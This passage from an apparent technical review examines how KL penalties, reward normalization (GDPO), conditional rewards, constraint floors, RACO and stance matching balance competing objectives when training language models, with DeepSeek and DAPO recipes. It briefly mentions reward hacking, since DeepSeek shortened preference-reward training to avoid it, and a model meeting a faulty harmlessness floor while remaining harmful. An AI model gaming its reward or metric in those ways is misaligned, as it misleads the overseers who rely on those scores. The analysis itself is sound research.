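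The proposed remedy, also called ARMOR, adds a correct solution from the reference model to each group of sampled responses, so that the policy keeps learning from solutions it might otherwise abandon. It also replaces the KL penalty with an objective based on a mixture of the policy and the reference model. With these changes, the competition score kept improving over longer training. This supports the view that showing a model what it should retain can work better than penalizing it for changing, although correctness was still the only goal in these experiments.

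### Changing the divergence

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also use the reference model's own solutions to preserve what the model can already do. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and write database queries. After training with reverse KL or with no KL term, the models correctly answered only about 85% of the problems they could previously solve. The models were also often less likely than the original model to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with reverse KL did worse than those trained with no penalty.

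DPH-RL first samples several answers to each problem from the reference model and separates the problems it nearly always solves from the rest. On the harder problems, the policy learns from the reward with no penalty. On the easier ones, it learns only to stay close to the reference model. Closeness is measured by either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. The coefficient sets the weight of the easier problems in training.

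With forward KL, the penalty amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's correct answers. Forward KL equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the policy gives to the reference model's responses, so reducing it makes those responses more likely. The model therefore keeps training on its old solutions while it learns new ones. Li and colleagues report that DPH-RL beat GRPO on a single attempt and over many attempts, and prevented most of the forgetting on unfamiliar tasks.

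GX-Chen and colleagues found that a weak forward KL penalty also concentrates the policy on one kind of response, which appears to conflict with these results. However, they analysed a reward and a penalty acting on the same prompt. DPH-RL applies no reward to the mastered problems, so training on them doesn't push the policy away from the reference model, though learning on the harder problems can still change the policy's answers to the mastered ones through the shared parameters. DPH-RL also differs from standard GRPO in both the divergence it uses and the problems it applies the divergence to, so its advantage over GRPO alone cannot show which change mattered more.

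Using separate prompts for rehearsal and for reward may help balance objectives as much as changing the divergence does. Developers could rehearse the reference model's responses on prompts where they already serve a neglected objective, and let the reward change behaviour on other prompts. This would work only if the reference model already served that objective well.

### From one reward to several

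A policy trained on a weighted sum of rewards responds to the total. An experiment with a single reward therefore shows what can happen when the total strongly favours one kind of response. The same β may work much better when a second reward favours the other kind. In the hierarchy run on Llama-3.1, the median reward gap of 0.42 multiplies the odds by more than a billion at β = 0.02. If a second reward favoured the other kind of response by 0.38, the total gap would be 0.04, and the odds would change by a factor of only 7.4.

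Single-reward tests can also give results that are too optimistic, because they leave out the effects of rewards that vary on different scales. In the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, rewards did vary this way, and one gained far more influence than its weight implied. A forced choice between two options also rules out a compromise that serves both sides. Dierking and colleagues caution that their one-sided training does not represent deployed models, which usually learn from many objectives and values together.

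The mathematics and route-finding experiments are the least relevant to balancing objectives, because every correct solution serves the same objective. The value experiments are more relevant because their two options serve different aims, and the InstructGPT experiments are the most relevant because the developers wanted to improve instruction-following while keeping benchmark skills intact. None of these experiments varied β while tracking two separately rewarded objectives. The results below show which unrewarded behaviour a penalty can protect, and with what drawbacks, but they do not identify a coefficient that would keep two rewards in balance.

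| Study | What the researchers varied | What lasted or improved | What declined or failed to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Distance from the reference model | Quality, at small distances | Quality, at large distances |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | β, including 0 and 2 | Human ratings, best at 0.01–0.02 | Human ratings, poor at 0 and 2 |
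| Dierking and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Amount of training, with no penalty | Some ability to argue for the other side in prose | Original default; nearly all multiple-choice steerability |
| Dierking and colleagues, DPO | β from 0.05 to 2 | Steerability, above 80% at β = 2 | Original default, at every β |
| Dierking and colleagues, RLHF | β from 0.001 to 0.2 | Original lean, mostly at β = 0.05 and above | Steerability, at every β |
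| Wang and colleagues | Strength of the penalty, including none | Variety of routes, with a penalty | Training accuracy, with a penalty |
| Lu and colleagues | β of 0.001 and 0.04 | Stable training for longer at 0.04 | Accuracy at 0.04, compared with varied prompts |
| Huang and colleagues | β from 0.001 to 1 | Competition score, at β = 1 | Competition score at 0.1 and below; further progress at 1 |
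| Li and colleagues | Type of divergence and the problems it covers | Earlier skills and variety, with rehearsal | About 15% of previously solved problems, with reverse KL or no penalty |

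## Experiments that train on several rewards at once

The way a training algorithm combines several rewards into one signal can hide which objective a response served. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), mostly at NVIDIA, studied this in *GDPO*. They trained models on two or three rewards at once in tool use, mathematics and programming, and compared GRPO with their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO).

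### How GRPO merges different results

GRPO computes an advantage for each sampled response by subtracting the group's average total reward from the response's total reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the first response earns nothing. If the second earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If it earns both, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap in reward. GDPO instead calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds the results, so earning both counts twice as much as earning one.

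| Total rewards of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

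The conference summary of *GDPO* gives a more practical example, in which GRPO gives the same score to an accurate but wordy response and a brief but wrong one. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't always fix this. If those are the only two responses in the group and the rewards have equal weights, each response has advantages of 0.71 on one reward and −0.71 on the other, which sum to zero. The advantages also cancel in a three-response example where two responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages.

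In a more varied group, GDPO does give the two different advantages, though it doesn't always favour the accurate one. Suppose half of 16 responses are correct, and all are short except one of the correct ones. GRPO gives the long correct response the same advantage as a short wrong one. Under GDPO, before the batch rescaling, the long correct response gets −2.78 and a short wrong one gets −0.72. The long response does worse because it is the only one to miss the length reward, and dividing by that reward's small standard deviation magnifies the miss. Training therefore still discourages long responses even when nearly every response is short enough.

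Separate normalization also gives rewards with different ranges equal influence, which addresses the problem Ichihara and colleagues found in their translation experiment. In the tool-use experiment, one reward was 0 or 1 depending on whether the output format was correct, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 for calling the right tools with the right parameters. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method and averaged the results on a public test of tool use. With GRPO, average accuracy was 30.2% and 76.3% of responses were in the correct format. With GDPO, the figures were 32.8% and 80.7%. The differences were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

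Some earlier work removes the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, which makes earning both rewards count for more than earning one. In the tool-use experiment, this version reached 29.3% accuracy, close to that of ordinary GRPO, but none of its responses had the correct format, which was the other objective.

### The easier reward wins

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues used two rewards that often conflict. A response earned 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition-level problems, sampling 16 responses per problem.

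In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. Under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply, so both objectives were getting worse at the end of the run.

Accuracy fell most clearly on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, including results for a version of the length reward that is given only for correct answers.

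| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, GRPO and GDPO both made responses much shorter and lowered accuracy on AIME. But the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across all five mathematics tests rose slightly, from 68.0% to 68.3% under GRPO and 68.8% under GDPO. The length limit did less harm on the easier tests because they needed fewer long answers.

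GDPO's advantage in accuracy was also less consistent than the researchers described. Across three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. The three-point gap between the methods on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model is about one problem, because AIME has only 30 problems a year. The evidence that GDPO controls length better is stronger, because its models exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons.

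Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on the share of AIME responses over the length limit, which went from 2.1% to 2.3% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% under GDPO. Even at a weight of 0.25, the share was below 5% with both methods. Accuracy changed somewhat more. Under GRPO it rose from 50.2% to 52.1% at a weight of 0.5 and 53.3% at 0.25, still below the original model's 55.4%.

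Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, because a model can shorten almost any response but often can't get the answer right. Suppose a long attempt at a problem is correct 60% of the time and a short attempt 20%. With both rewards weighted at 1, the long attempt earns 0.6 on average, while the short one earns 1.2, of which 1 is for length. At a length weight of 0.5, the short attempt still earns more, at 0.7. At 0.25, it earns 0.45, and the long attempt becomes the better choice. Lowering the length weight therefore has little effect until it falls below the gain in accuracy from a longer attempt, which is 0.4 in this example.

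### Making one reward depend on another

Giving the length reward only for correct answers changes this calculation. In the same example, with equal weights, a short attempt gets both rewards 20% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.4. The long attempt still averages 0.6, so training favors long reasoning on hard problems. On easy problems, where a short attempt is almost as accurate as a long one, training still favors short attempts.

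With the conditional reward, correctness fell only slightly early in training and then recovered. Training with GDPO brought final AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the original model's, even though far fewer responses exceeded the length limit. It also raised average accuracy across the five tests to 70.4%, with 4.9% of responses over the limit. GRPO models used more of the extra length but gained less from it, and their average accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

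Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect on length once the reward was conditional. Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of AIME responses over the limit from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO, the share rose from 12.3% to 32.8% with no gain in AIME accuracy, which was 57.7% at both weights.

The researchers then used a conditional length reward in programming and added a third reward for code that ran without errors. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, adding the third reward under GDPO cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%. The pass rate barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%, and the share of responses over the length limit rose from 14.3% to 15.8%. On Taco, another test, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. Adding an objective can therefore worsen performance on an existing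 one even when developers normalize each reward separately.

A conditional reward suits objectives with a clear order of priority, such as correctness before brevity, because few people want a brief wrong answer. It suits helpfulness and harmlessness less well. If a model received the reward for harmlessness only when its response was also helpful, it would get no reward for correctly refusing a dangerous request.

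### The KL penalty in these runs

*GDPO* lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 for tool use and 0.0005 for mathematics and programming in its appendices. Liu and colleagues tested the effects of normalization, weights and conditional rewards under these weak penalties. They did not vary the coefficient within a task, so their comparisons can't show whether a stronger penalty would have protected accuracy.

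The odds formula suggests that the penalty was very weak. At β = 0.0005, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million. This is a rough guide because normalization changes the scale of the rewards, but the results are consistent with it. The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME responses that exceeded the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% or less, so the penalty did almost nothing to preserve the original lengths.

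The developers wanted that change. The original model was accurate but wordy, so a stronger penalty would have pulled the policy toward both. It might have prevented the loss on AIME, but it probably would also have undone much of the reduction in length. The conditional reward kept the accuracy without requiring the model to stay wordy on problems it could solve briefly.

### Minimum scores for secondary objectives

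Another way to protect objectives is to maximize the main one while requiring the average score on each of the others to stay above a set minimum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes a general form of this method that also keeps the KL penalty.

The algorithm gives each floor a multiplier, a weight on that objective that changes during training. The multiplier rises while the objective's average score is below the floor, which makes the objective count for more in the total reward. It falls while the score is above the floor, but never below zero. For any set of multipliers, the optimal policy follows the odds formula, with the multipliers included in the reward.

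In the even case, half of the reference model's responses serve objective A and half serve objective B. Each response earns 1 on the objective it serves, and the developers want to maximize A while keeping B at 20% or more. At β = 0.1, a multiplier of 0.86 on B reduces the gap in total reward between A and B responses from 1 to 0.14, which gives an 80/20 split. At β = 0.01, a multiplier of 0.986 gives the same split. At β = 1, B already has 27%, so the multiplier is zero. The 20% floor therefore protects B at every β, while the KL penalty alone does not.

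A small β makes the multiplier harder to set, because a small error can shift the model from one objective to the other. At β = 0.01, B's share is 5% with a multiplier of 0.97, 50% with 1, and 95% with 1.03.

Even without this sensitivity, the standard updates may never settle. The policy and the multiplier react to each other, so they can circle the solution. The paper illustrates this with a simple problem in which each variable's update depends only on the other's current value. If the product of the step size and the strength of this dependence is 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or about 64% over 100 steps. The average of all the steps can still approach the solution, but developers deploy the model from the last step.

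The paper's remedy, optimistic primal-dual training, predicts where the policy and the multipliers will move and uses those predictions to make the actual updates, which damps the circling. The paper proves that the last policy converges to the optimum if the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses. Real models can represent only some distributions, and for them the paper proves that the policy converges to a region around the optimum. The size of that region depends on estimation errors and the limits of the model.

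The proof also assumes that at least one policy can meet every floor with some margin. If developers set the floors too high, no amount of training will meet them all. Because each floor applies to an average over all prompts, a model could meet a harmlessness floor by doing very well on ordinary requests and still fail on a small number of dangerous ones.

MOPO, a method from Agnihotri's (2025) thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximizes a primary objective while keeping the secondary ones above adjustable floors. Each of its updates has an explicit formula, and Agnihotri reports that the method works on models with several billion parameters and is not very sensitive to its settings. He tested it on an assistant task and on Reddit summaries. Here too, the developers decide which objective is primary and where to set the floors for the others.

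### Resolving conflicts between updates

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method meant to protect objectives at each training step, whereas floors protect an objective's average score. RACO trains the model directly on comparisons of responses. Each objective has its own DPO loss, and the gradient of that loss indicates how to change the model's parameters to serve the objective.

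Ordinary weighted training adds these gradients using the developers' weights. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, and the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the weighted step will improve quality and worsen brevity. RACO builds on the earlier technique of conflict-averse gradient descent, which searches near the weighted step for a direction that most helps whichever objective would gain least. A setting called the correction radius limits how far the search can move from the weighted step.

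Chen and colleagues found that the earlier technique often overcorrected in favour of the objective with the smaller weight, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its original weight. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the uncapped shares are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap changes the shares to 0.3 and 0.2. The second objective then accounts for 40% of the correction instead of 70%.

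The RACO paper proves that any point where training settles is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change to the model would improve every objective at once. The ordinary weighted loss is also flat at that point, so RACO keeps the weighted sum as its goal but changes the route that training takes. The route can matter because a large model's loss has many flat points, some better than others. Being Pareto-critical doesn't guarantee balance, because a model that serves one objective perfectly and ignores the other can meet the definition.

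The researchers tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. In 60% of the pairs, people judged the longer summary better, so quality and brevity conflicted. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared RACO with weighted DPO and with AMoPO, another method for several objectives. When the weights were uneven, RACO improved both objectives, while the other two methods generally improved the one with the larger weight and worsened the other. These results measure how strongly each model favours one existing summary over another, so they don't directly show how good or how short its own summaries would be.

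A second test did use the models' own summaries. Judge models scored them for quality and faithfulness to the original post, and RACO again achieved better combinations of the two scores than the alternatives.

The results on safety were more mixed. The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma models on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then had GPT-5.1 judge the responses, giving priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO's win rates against the alternatives ranged from 53% to 77%. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.2, RACO won 79% of the time against one alternative in one comparison but only 43% in another. With most of the weight on harmlessness, RACO's models tended to be slightly less harmless than the alternatives but much more helpful, and a judge that puts harmlessness first would not favor that combination.

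DPO's loss includes a reference model and a coefficient β, so RACO keeps an anchor to the reference model for each objective. Chen and colleagues' main ablations vary the cap and the correction radius rather than β. The radius they chose ranged from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models to 0.8 for the base models, so a developer who adopts RACO has another setting to tune.

### Setting the mix of perspectives directly

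After showing that one-sided training pushes a model's default answers toward one side, Dierking and colleagues proposed penalizing the loss of balance itself. The developers specify a target mix, such as half of the responses favouring individual choice and half favouring the group. Training then maximizes:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) − γ × KL(mix ‖ target)

The mix is the share of the policy's responses that express each perspective. The coefficient γ is the penalty per nat of divergence from the target, and is the inverse of the corresponding parameter in the paper. The new penalty depends only on the shares, so the model can change its wording, length or reasoning within a perspective without increasing the penalty.

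Dierking and colleagues prove that the optimal policy keeps the same distribution of responses within each perspective as ordinary training and changes only how often each perspective appears. The optimal shares lie between those of ordinary training and the target. For two perspectives, each with a single level of reward, the optimal odds are:

(reference odds)^(β/(β + γ)) × (target odds)^(γ/(β + γ)) × exp(reward gap/(β + γ))

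If γ is zero, this is the usual odds formula. Otherwise, γ reduces the effect of the reference model's lean. Suppose the reference model splits 90/10, the two perspectives earn equal rewards, and the target is an even split. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the optimal split is about 55/45, while a KL penalty alone would keep it at 90/10.

Their limit result describes what happens as β approaches zero while γ stays fixed. Each perspective's share becomes proportional to:

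target share × exp(highest reward within the perspective/γ)

The result no longer depends on the reference model's shares. Every perspective in the target keeps a positive share, however small β gets. If the target splits responses evenly between two perspectives, with a reward gap of 1 and γ = 1, the lower-reward perspective keeps 27% of the responses.

This share can still be tiny if γ is small, because γ now has the role that β had in the even case. The share is 0.005% at γ = 0.1, and keeping it at 20% or more requires a γ of at least 0.72. A large γ restrains only the mix, while a β of 0.72 would also restrain the model's improvement within each perspective. Developers can therefore combine a large γ with a small β to allow that improvement.

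In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, a language model identifies which questions involve the chosen disagreement, then rates each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between the two sides. The algorithm compares recent ratings with the target and gives extra reward to answers on the underrepresented parts of the scale.

It pools the ratings across questions, because measuring the mix for each question would require too many samples. A model could therefore match the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues argue that matching the pooled mix is a sensible goal in deployment, where users see the overall proportions rather than repeated answers to one question. But the theorems apply to each prompt separately, so they don't guarantee the pooled results.

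The preliminary test consisted of two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mix for another, with β = 0.01 and γ = 1.

| Rewarded side | Probability of the rewarded side | Dimension with a target mix | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 43% to 97% | Attitudes to authority | 0.58 to 0.24 nats |
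| Indulgence | 82% to 91% | Individual against group | 1.12 to 0.67 nats |

In both runs, the mix moved toward the target while the reward took effect on the other dimension. The second run improved mainly because neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%, and the target included none. Many of the second run's questions about individuals and groups also involved indulgence, and on those questions the reward worked against the target.

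The test compares each trained model with its starting point rather than with a model trained on the reward alone, so it doesn't isolate the new penalty's effect. It also placed the reward and the target on different dimensions, which made the task easier. The limit result describes the harder case, where the reward favours one perspective and the target requires both.

### What each method holds fixed

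These methods differ from the KL penalty mainly in what they protect, and therefore in what the developers have to decide.

| Method | What it protects | What the developers choose |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Closeness to all of the reference model's behaviour | The reference model and β |
| GDPO | Equal scaling of the rewards | The weights |
| Conditional reward | Priority of one objective over another | The order of priority and the standard to meet first |
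| Floors, as in MOPO and primal-dual training | A minimum average score on each secondary objective | The main objective and the floors |
| RACO | Progress on every objective during training, where possible | The weights and the correction radius |
| Stance-distribution matching | The share of responses that express each perspective | The target mix, γ and a judge |

Of these methods, only the KL penalty doesn't require anyone to state the desired balance. This helps when developers can't define or measure an objective, but the balance then comes from the data that produced the reference model, and perhaps nobody chose it. The other methods require developers to choose a balance explicitly, which lets them discuss and revise it. These methods also need a reliable measure of each objective. If the harmlessness score is faulty, a model could meet the harmlessness floor and still be harmful,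 and a biased judge would produce the wrong mix of perspectives.

If only 10% of the reference model's responses serve an objective, a floor of 30% or a target of 50% would raise that share, while a KL penalty would resist the increase. Neither the floor nor the target would preserve the model's grammar or general knowledge, which is one reason to keep a KL penalty as well, as primal-dual training and stance-distribution matching both do.

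These experiments don't show how large the penalty should be when rewards compete. Liu and colleagues used a single coefficient for each task, and Dierking and colleagues used 0.01 in both runs with a target mix. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the mathematics training with the same two rewards at several values of the coefficient β, and recording accuracy and response length at each. If accuracy on hard problems held steady only at values where responses also stayed long, the penalty would be preserving the reference model's behavior rather than balancing the two objectives.

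## What published training recipes do with the penalty

Developers of recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, tend to use a very weak KL penalty or none. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common penalty coefficient (β) when a program can check the answers, and describes β = 1 as far above the usual values. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and several other recipes have no penalty.

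Published recipes show which settings developers found workable, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because they also differ in their models, data, rewards and algorithms. Most of the evidence comes from open models, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their training settings.

### Removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning, has no KL term in its objective. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), DAPO's developers left it out to let the model explore more widely and to save memory. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for models with very long outputs, follows DAPO in this. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral AI's reasoning models, gives two reasons for dropping the penalty: under GRPO the policy moves far from the reference model anyway, and the benefit doesn't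 justify the compute needed to run a second model. The first reason counts only against a weak penalty, because a large enough β would hold the policy closer.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty keeps the policy near text that a learned reward model can score reliably, so it may be unnecessary when a program can check whether answers are correct and short. But accurate rewards can still conflict with each other. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, programs checked correctness and length, and accuracy on the hardest problems still fell as responses got shorter.

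*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs. It sets β to 0 because the reference model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, and a penalty would discourage both. The odds formula suggests that a small penalty would have discouraged them only slightly. If the reference model answers quickly once in 1,000 responses, quick answers need a reward lead of 0.28 to become as common as slow ones at β = 0.04, but only 0.007 at β = 0.001.

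*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics.

Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can stabilize training when the policy learns from responses that an older version of it generated, as often happens in large training runs. With this delay, training was unstable without a penalty and stable at β = 0.005, provided the algorithm computed the penalty suitably. Without the delay, the policy did best with no penalty on a test of predicting what programs would do.

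Recipes without a KL penalty still limit each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion from its value when the model generated the response, the reward stops pushing it further. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit is then measured from the new probabilities. Clipping therefore slows drift from the original model but doesn't limit the total drift. Besides removing the penalty, DAPO changed the clipping limits, the selection of questions and the treatment of overlong responses, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

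### Replacing the reference model

DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1 but periodically updated the reference model. It first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference model with the current policy, and it did the same in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek explains that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference model balances exploration against stability.

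Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, also update the reference model during training. They report accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on competition mathematics, but their method also changes the clipping and how the penalty is calculated.

Replacing the reference model during training lets small departures from the original model accumulate. Suppose the original model gives full and brief answers equally often, and full answers earn 0.0004 more reward. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a full answer by e^0.4, or about 1.5, so the split would stop at 60/40 if the reference model stayed fixed. R1-Zero's run replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which made 26 stages, and each stage would multiply the odds again.

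| Stages completed | Full answers | KL from that stage's reference model (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.002 | 0.60 |
| 26 | 99.997% | less than 0.00001 | 0.69 |

A developer who logged only the divergence from the current reference model would see that divergence shrink while brief answers disappeared. Also measuring the divergence from the original model would reveal the change.

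The table assumes that each stage reaches its optimum. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* measured how far real training falls short of this. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the next safety test from a set of eight, over eight rounds, each with β = 0.375 and a new reference model. If every round had reached its optimum, the result would have matched a single round at β = 0.047. The model's choices instead matched a single round at a β of about 0.14, and about 0.16 on a second task, choosing steps in a physics solution. Departures from the original reference model accumulated across rounds, but at about a third of the predicted rate.

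Replacing the reference model also changes which balance the penalty preserves. The new reference has whatever mix of objectives the policy has reached, so the penalty resists a return to the original mix. This helps if training has improved the balance, but is harmful if one objective has already crowded out another.

| Recipe | Coefficient | Reference model | Developers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
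| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Replaced by the current policy every 400 steps | Exploration with stable training |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain; weak or zero for mathematics | Used where there is a penalty | Better performance |
| *DAPO* | No penalty | None | Exploration and memory |
| *UloRL* | No penalty | None | Follows DAPO |
| *Magistral* | No penalty | None | Policy moves away regardless; computing cost |
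| *Learning When to Think* | 0 | None | Exploration of rare behaviours |

### Why the stated coefficient can mislead

The same coefficient can restrain two models to very different degrees, partly because the scale of the rewards can differ. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the gap between correct and incorrect answers, which has the same effect as halving the coefficient β. If only one answer is correct, the gap roughly quadruples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's average without dividing, so in these cases a coefficient of 0.001 would be two to four times as strong there as in *DeepSeek-R1*.

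*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports an experiment with small models that fits this arithmetic. Training needed about as many successful groups with both a penalty at β = 1 and division by the standard deviation as it did with neither.

Another cause is the way the algorithm estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Shah and colleagues compare two common formulas, K1 and K3:

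K1 = ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

K3 = r − 1 − ln r, where r = reference model's probability / policy's probability

Both estimators average to the reverse KL, but developers often prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample. The algorithm can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO traditionally does, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes adding it to the loss as standard in GRPO.

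Whether the estimate goes in the loss or the reward matters because changing the policy affects the average estimate in two ways. It changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often each response occurs. Training accounts for only the first effect when the estimate is in the loss, and only the second when it is in the reward. In the earlier example, the policy gives full answers 90% of the time and the reference model gives them 50% of the time. For that example, the second column below gives the average pull on the log-odds toward an even split, before multiplication by β. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

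| Estimator and placement | Average pull toward the reference model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20, the correct value | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20, away from the reference model | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty adds only noise, because the pulls from full and brief answers cancel on average. K3 in the reward makes the imbalance worse. Brief answers have become much rarer than in the reference model, so K3 is 2.4 for a brief answer and 0.14 for a full one. Subtracting it from the reward discourages brief answers even more.

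K3 in the loss acts like a forward KL penalty on each token. On Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Accuracy was higher at smaller coefficients with both methods. But K3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower and the policy's entropy higher, which suggests that it preserved more of the reference model's range of outputs. That could matter more than accuracy to a developer trying to preserve a neglected objective, though these experiments used only one reward.

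In principle, K3 in the loss should protect a neglected objective well, because its average pull stays strong as the objective disappears, but nearly all of that pull comes from the rare responses that still meet the objective. If brief answers fall to 0.01% of responses, the average pull is 0.50, compared with 0.0009 for the correct reverse KL gradient. With 16 responses per prompt, only about one group in 625 contains a brief answer, and the algorithm gives that answer a weight of 5,000. The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such weights.

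DeepSeek corrected the K3 estimator by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This gives the correct reverse KL gradient, but that gradient does little to restore an objective the model has almost lost. Zhang and colleagues likewise identify a weighting error in GRPO's KL term. Differences in how the penalty is scaled, placed and estimated may also help explain why a coefficient of 0.01 preserved some variety under PPO but not under GRPO in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

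Some implementations also clip the logarithm of the probability ratio to a range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme samples don't destabilize training. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the error from clipping doesn't vanish with more data. In the earlier example of a policy that always complies with a dangerous request, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats, but with τ = 5 the algorithm counts only 5. Once the log ratio passes the limit, moving further from the reference model adds nothing to the penalty for that response.

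### How DeepSeek balanced several goals

R1-Zero was trained with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A weak penalty toward a changing reference model did not keep the reasoning readable. The base model may have contributed to the language mixing, since its training data was mostly Chinese and English.

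For R1, DeepSeek began with supervised training on readable, conversational examples and added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced task performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

A later stage of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the response received only the corresponding reward. The balance between the two goals therefore depended partly on the mix of prompts. This avoids adding the two rewards for a single response, but it also means that unnecessarily refusing a safety prompt loses no helpfulness reward.

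DeepSeek used the rewards based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The KL penalty was originally meant partly to prevent reward hacking, but DeepSeek also relied on a short schedule. If it kept replacing the reference model every 400 steps during this stage, the penalty in those last 400 steps held the policy close to a model that had already had at least 1,200 steps of the stage's reasoning training.

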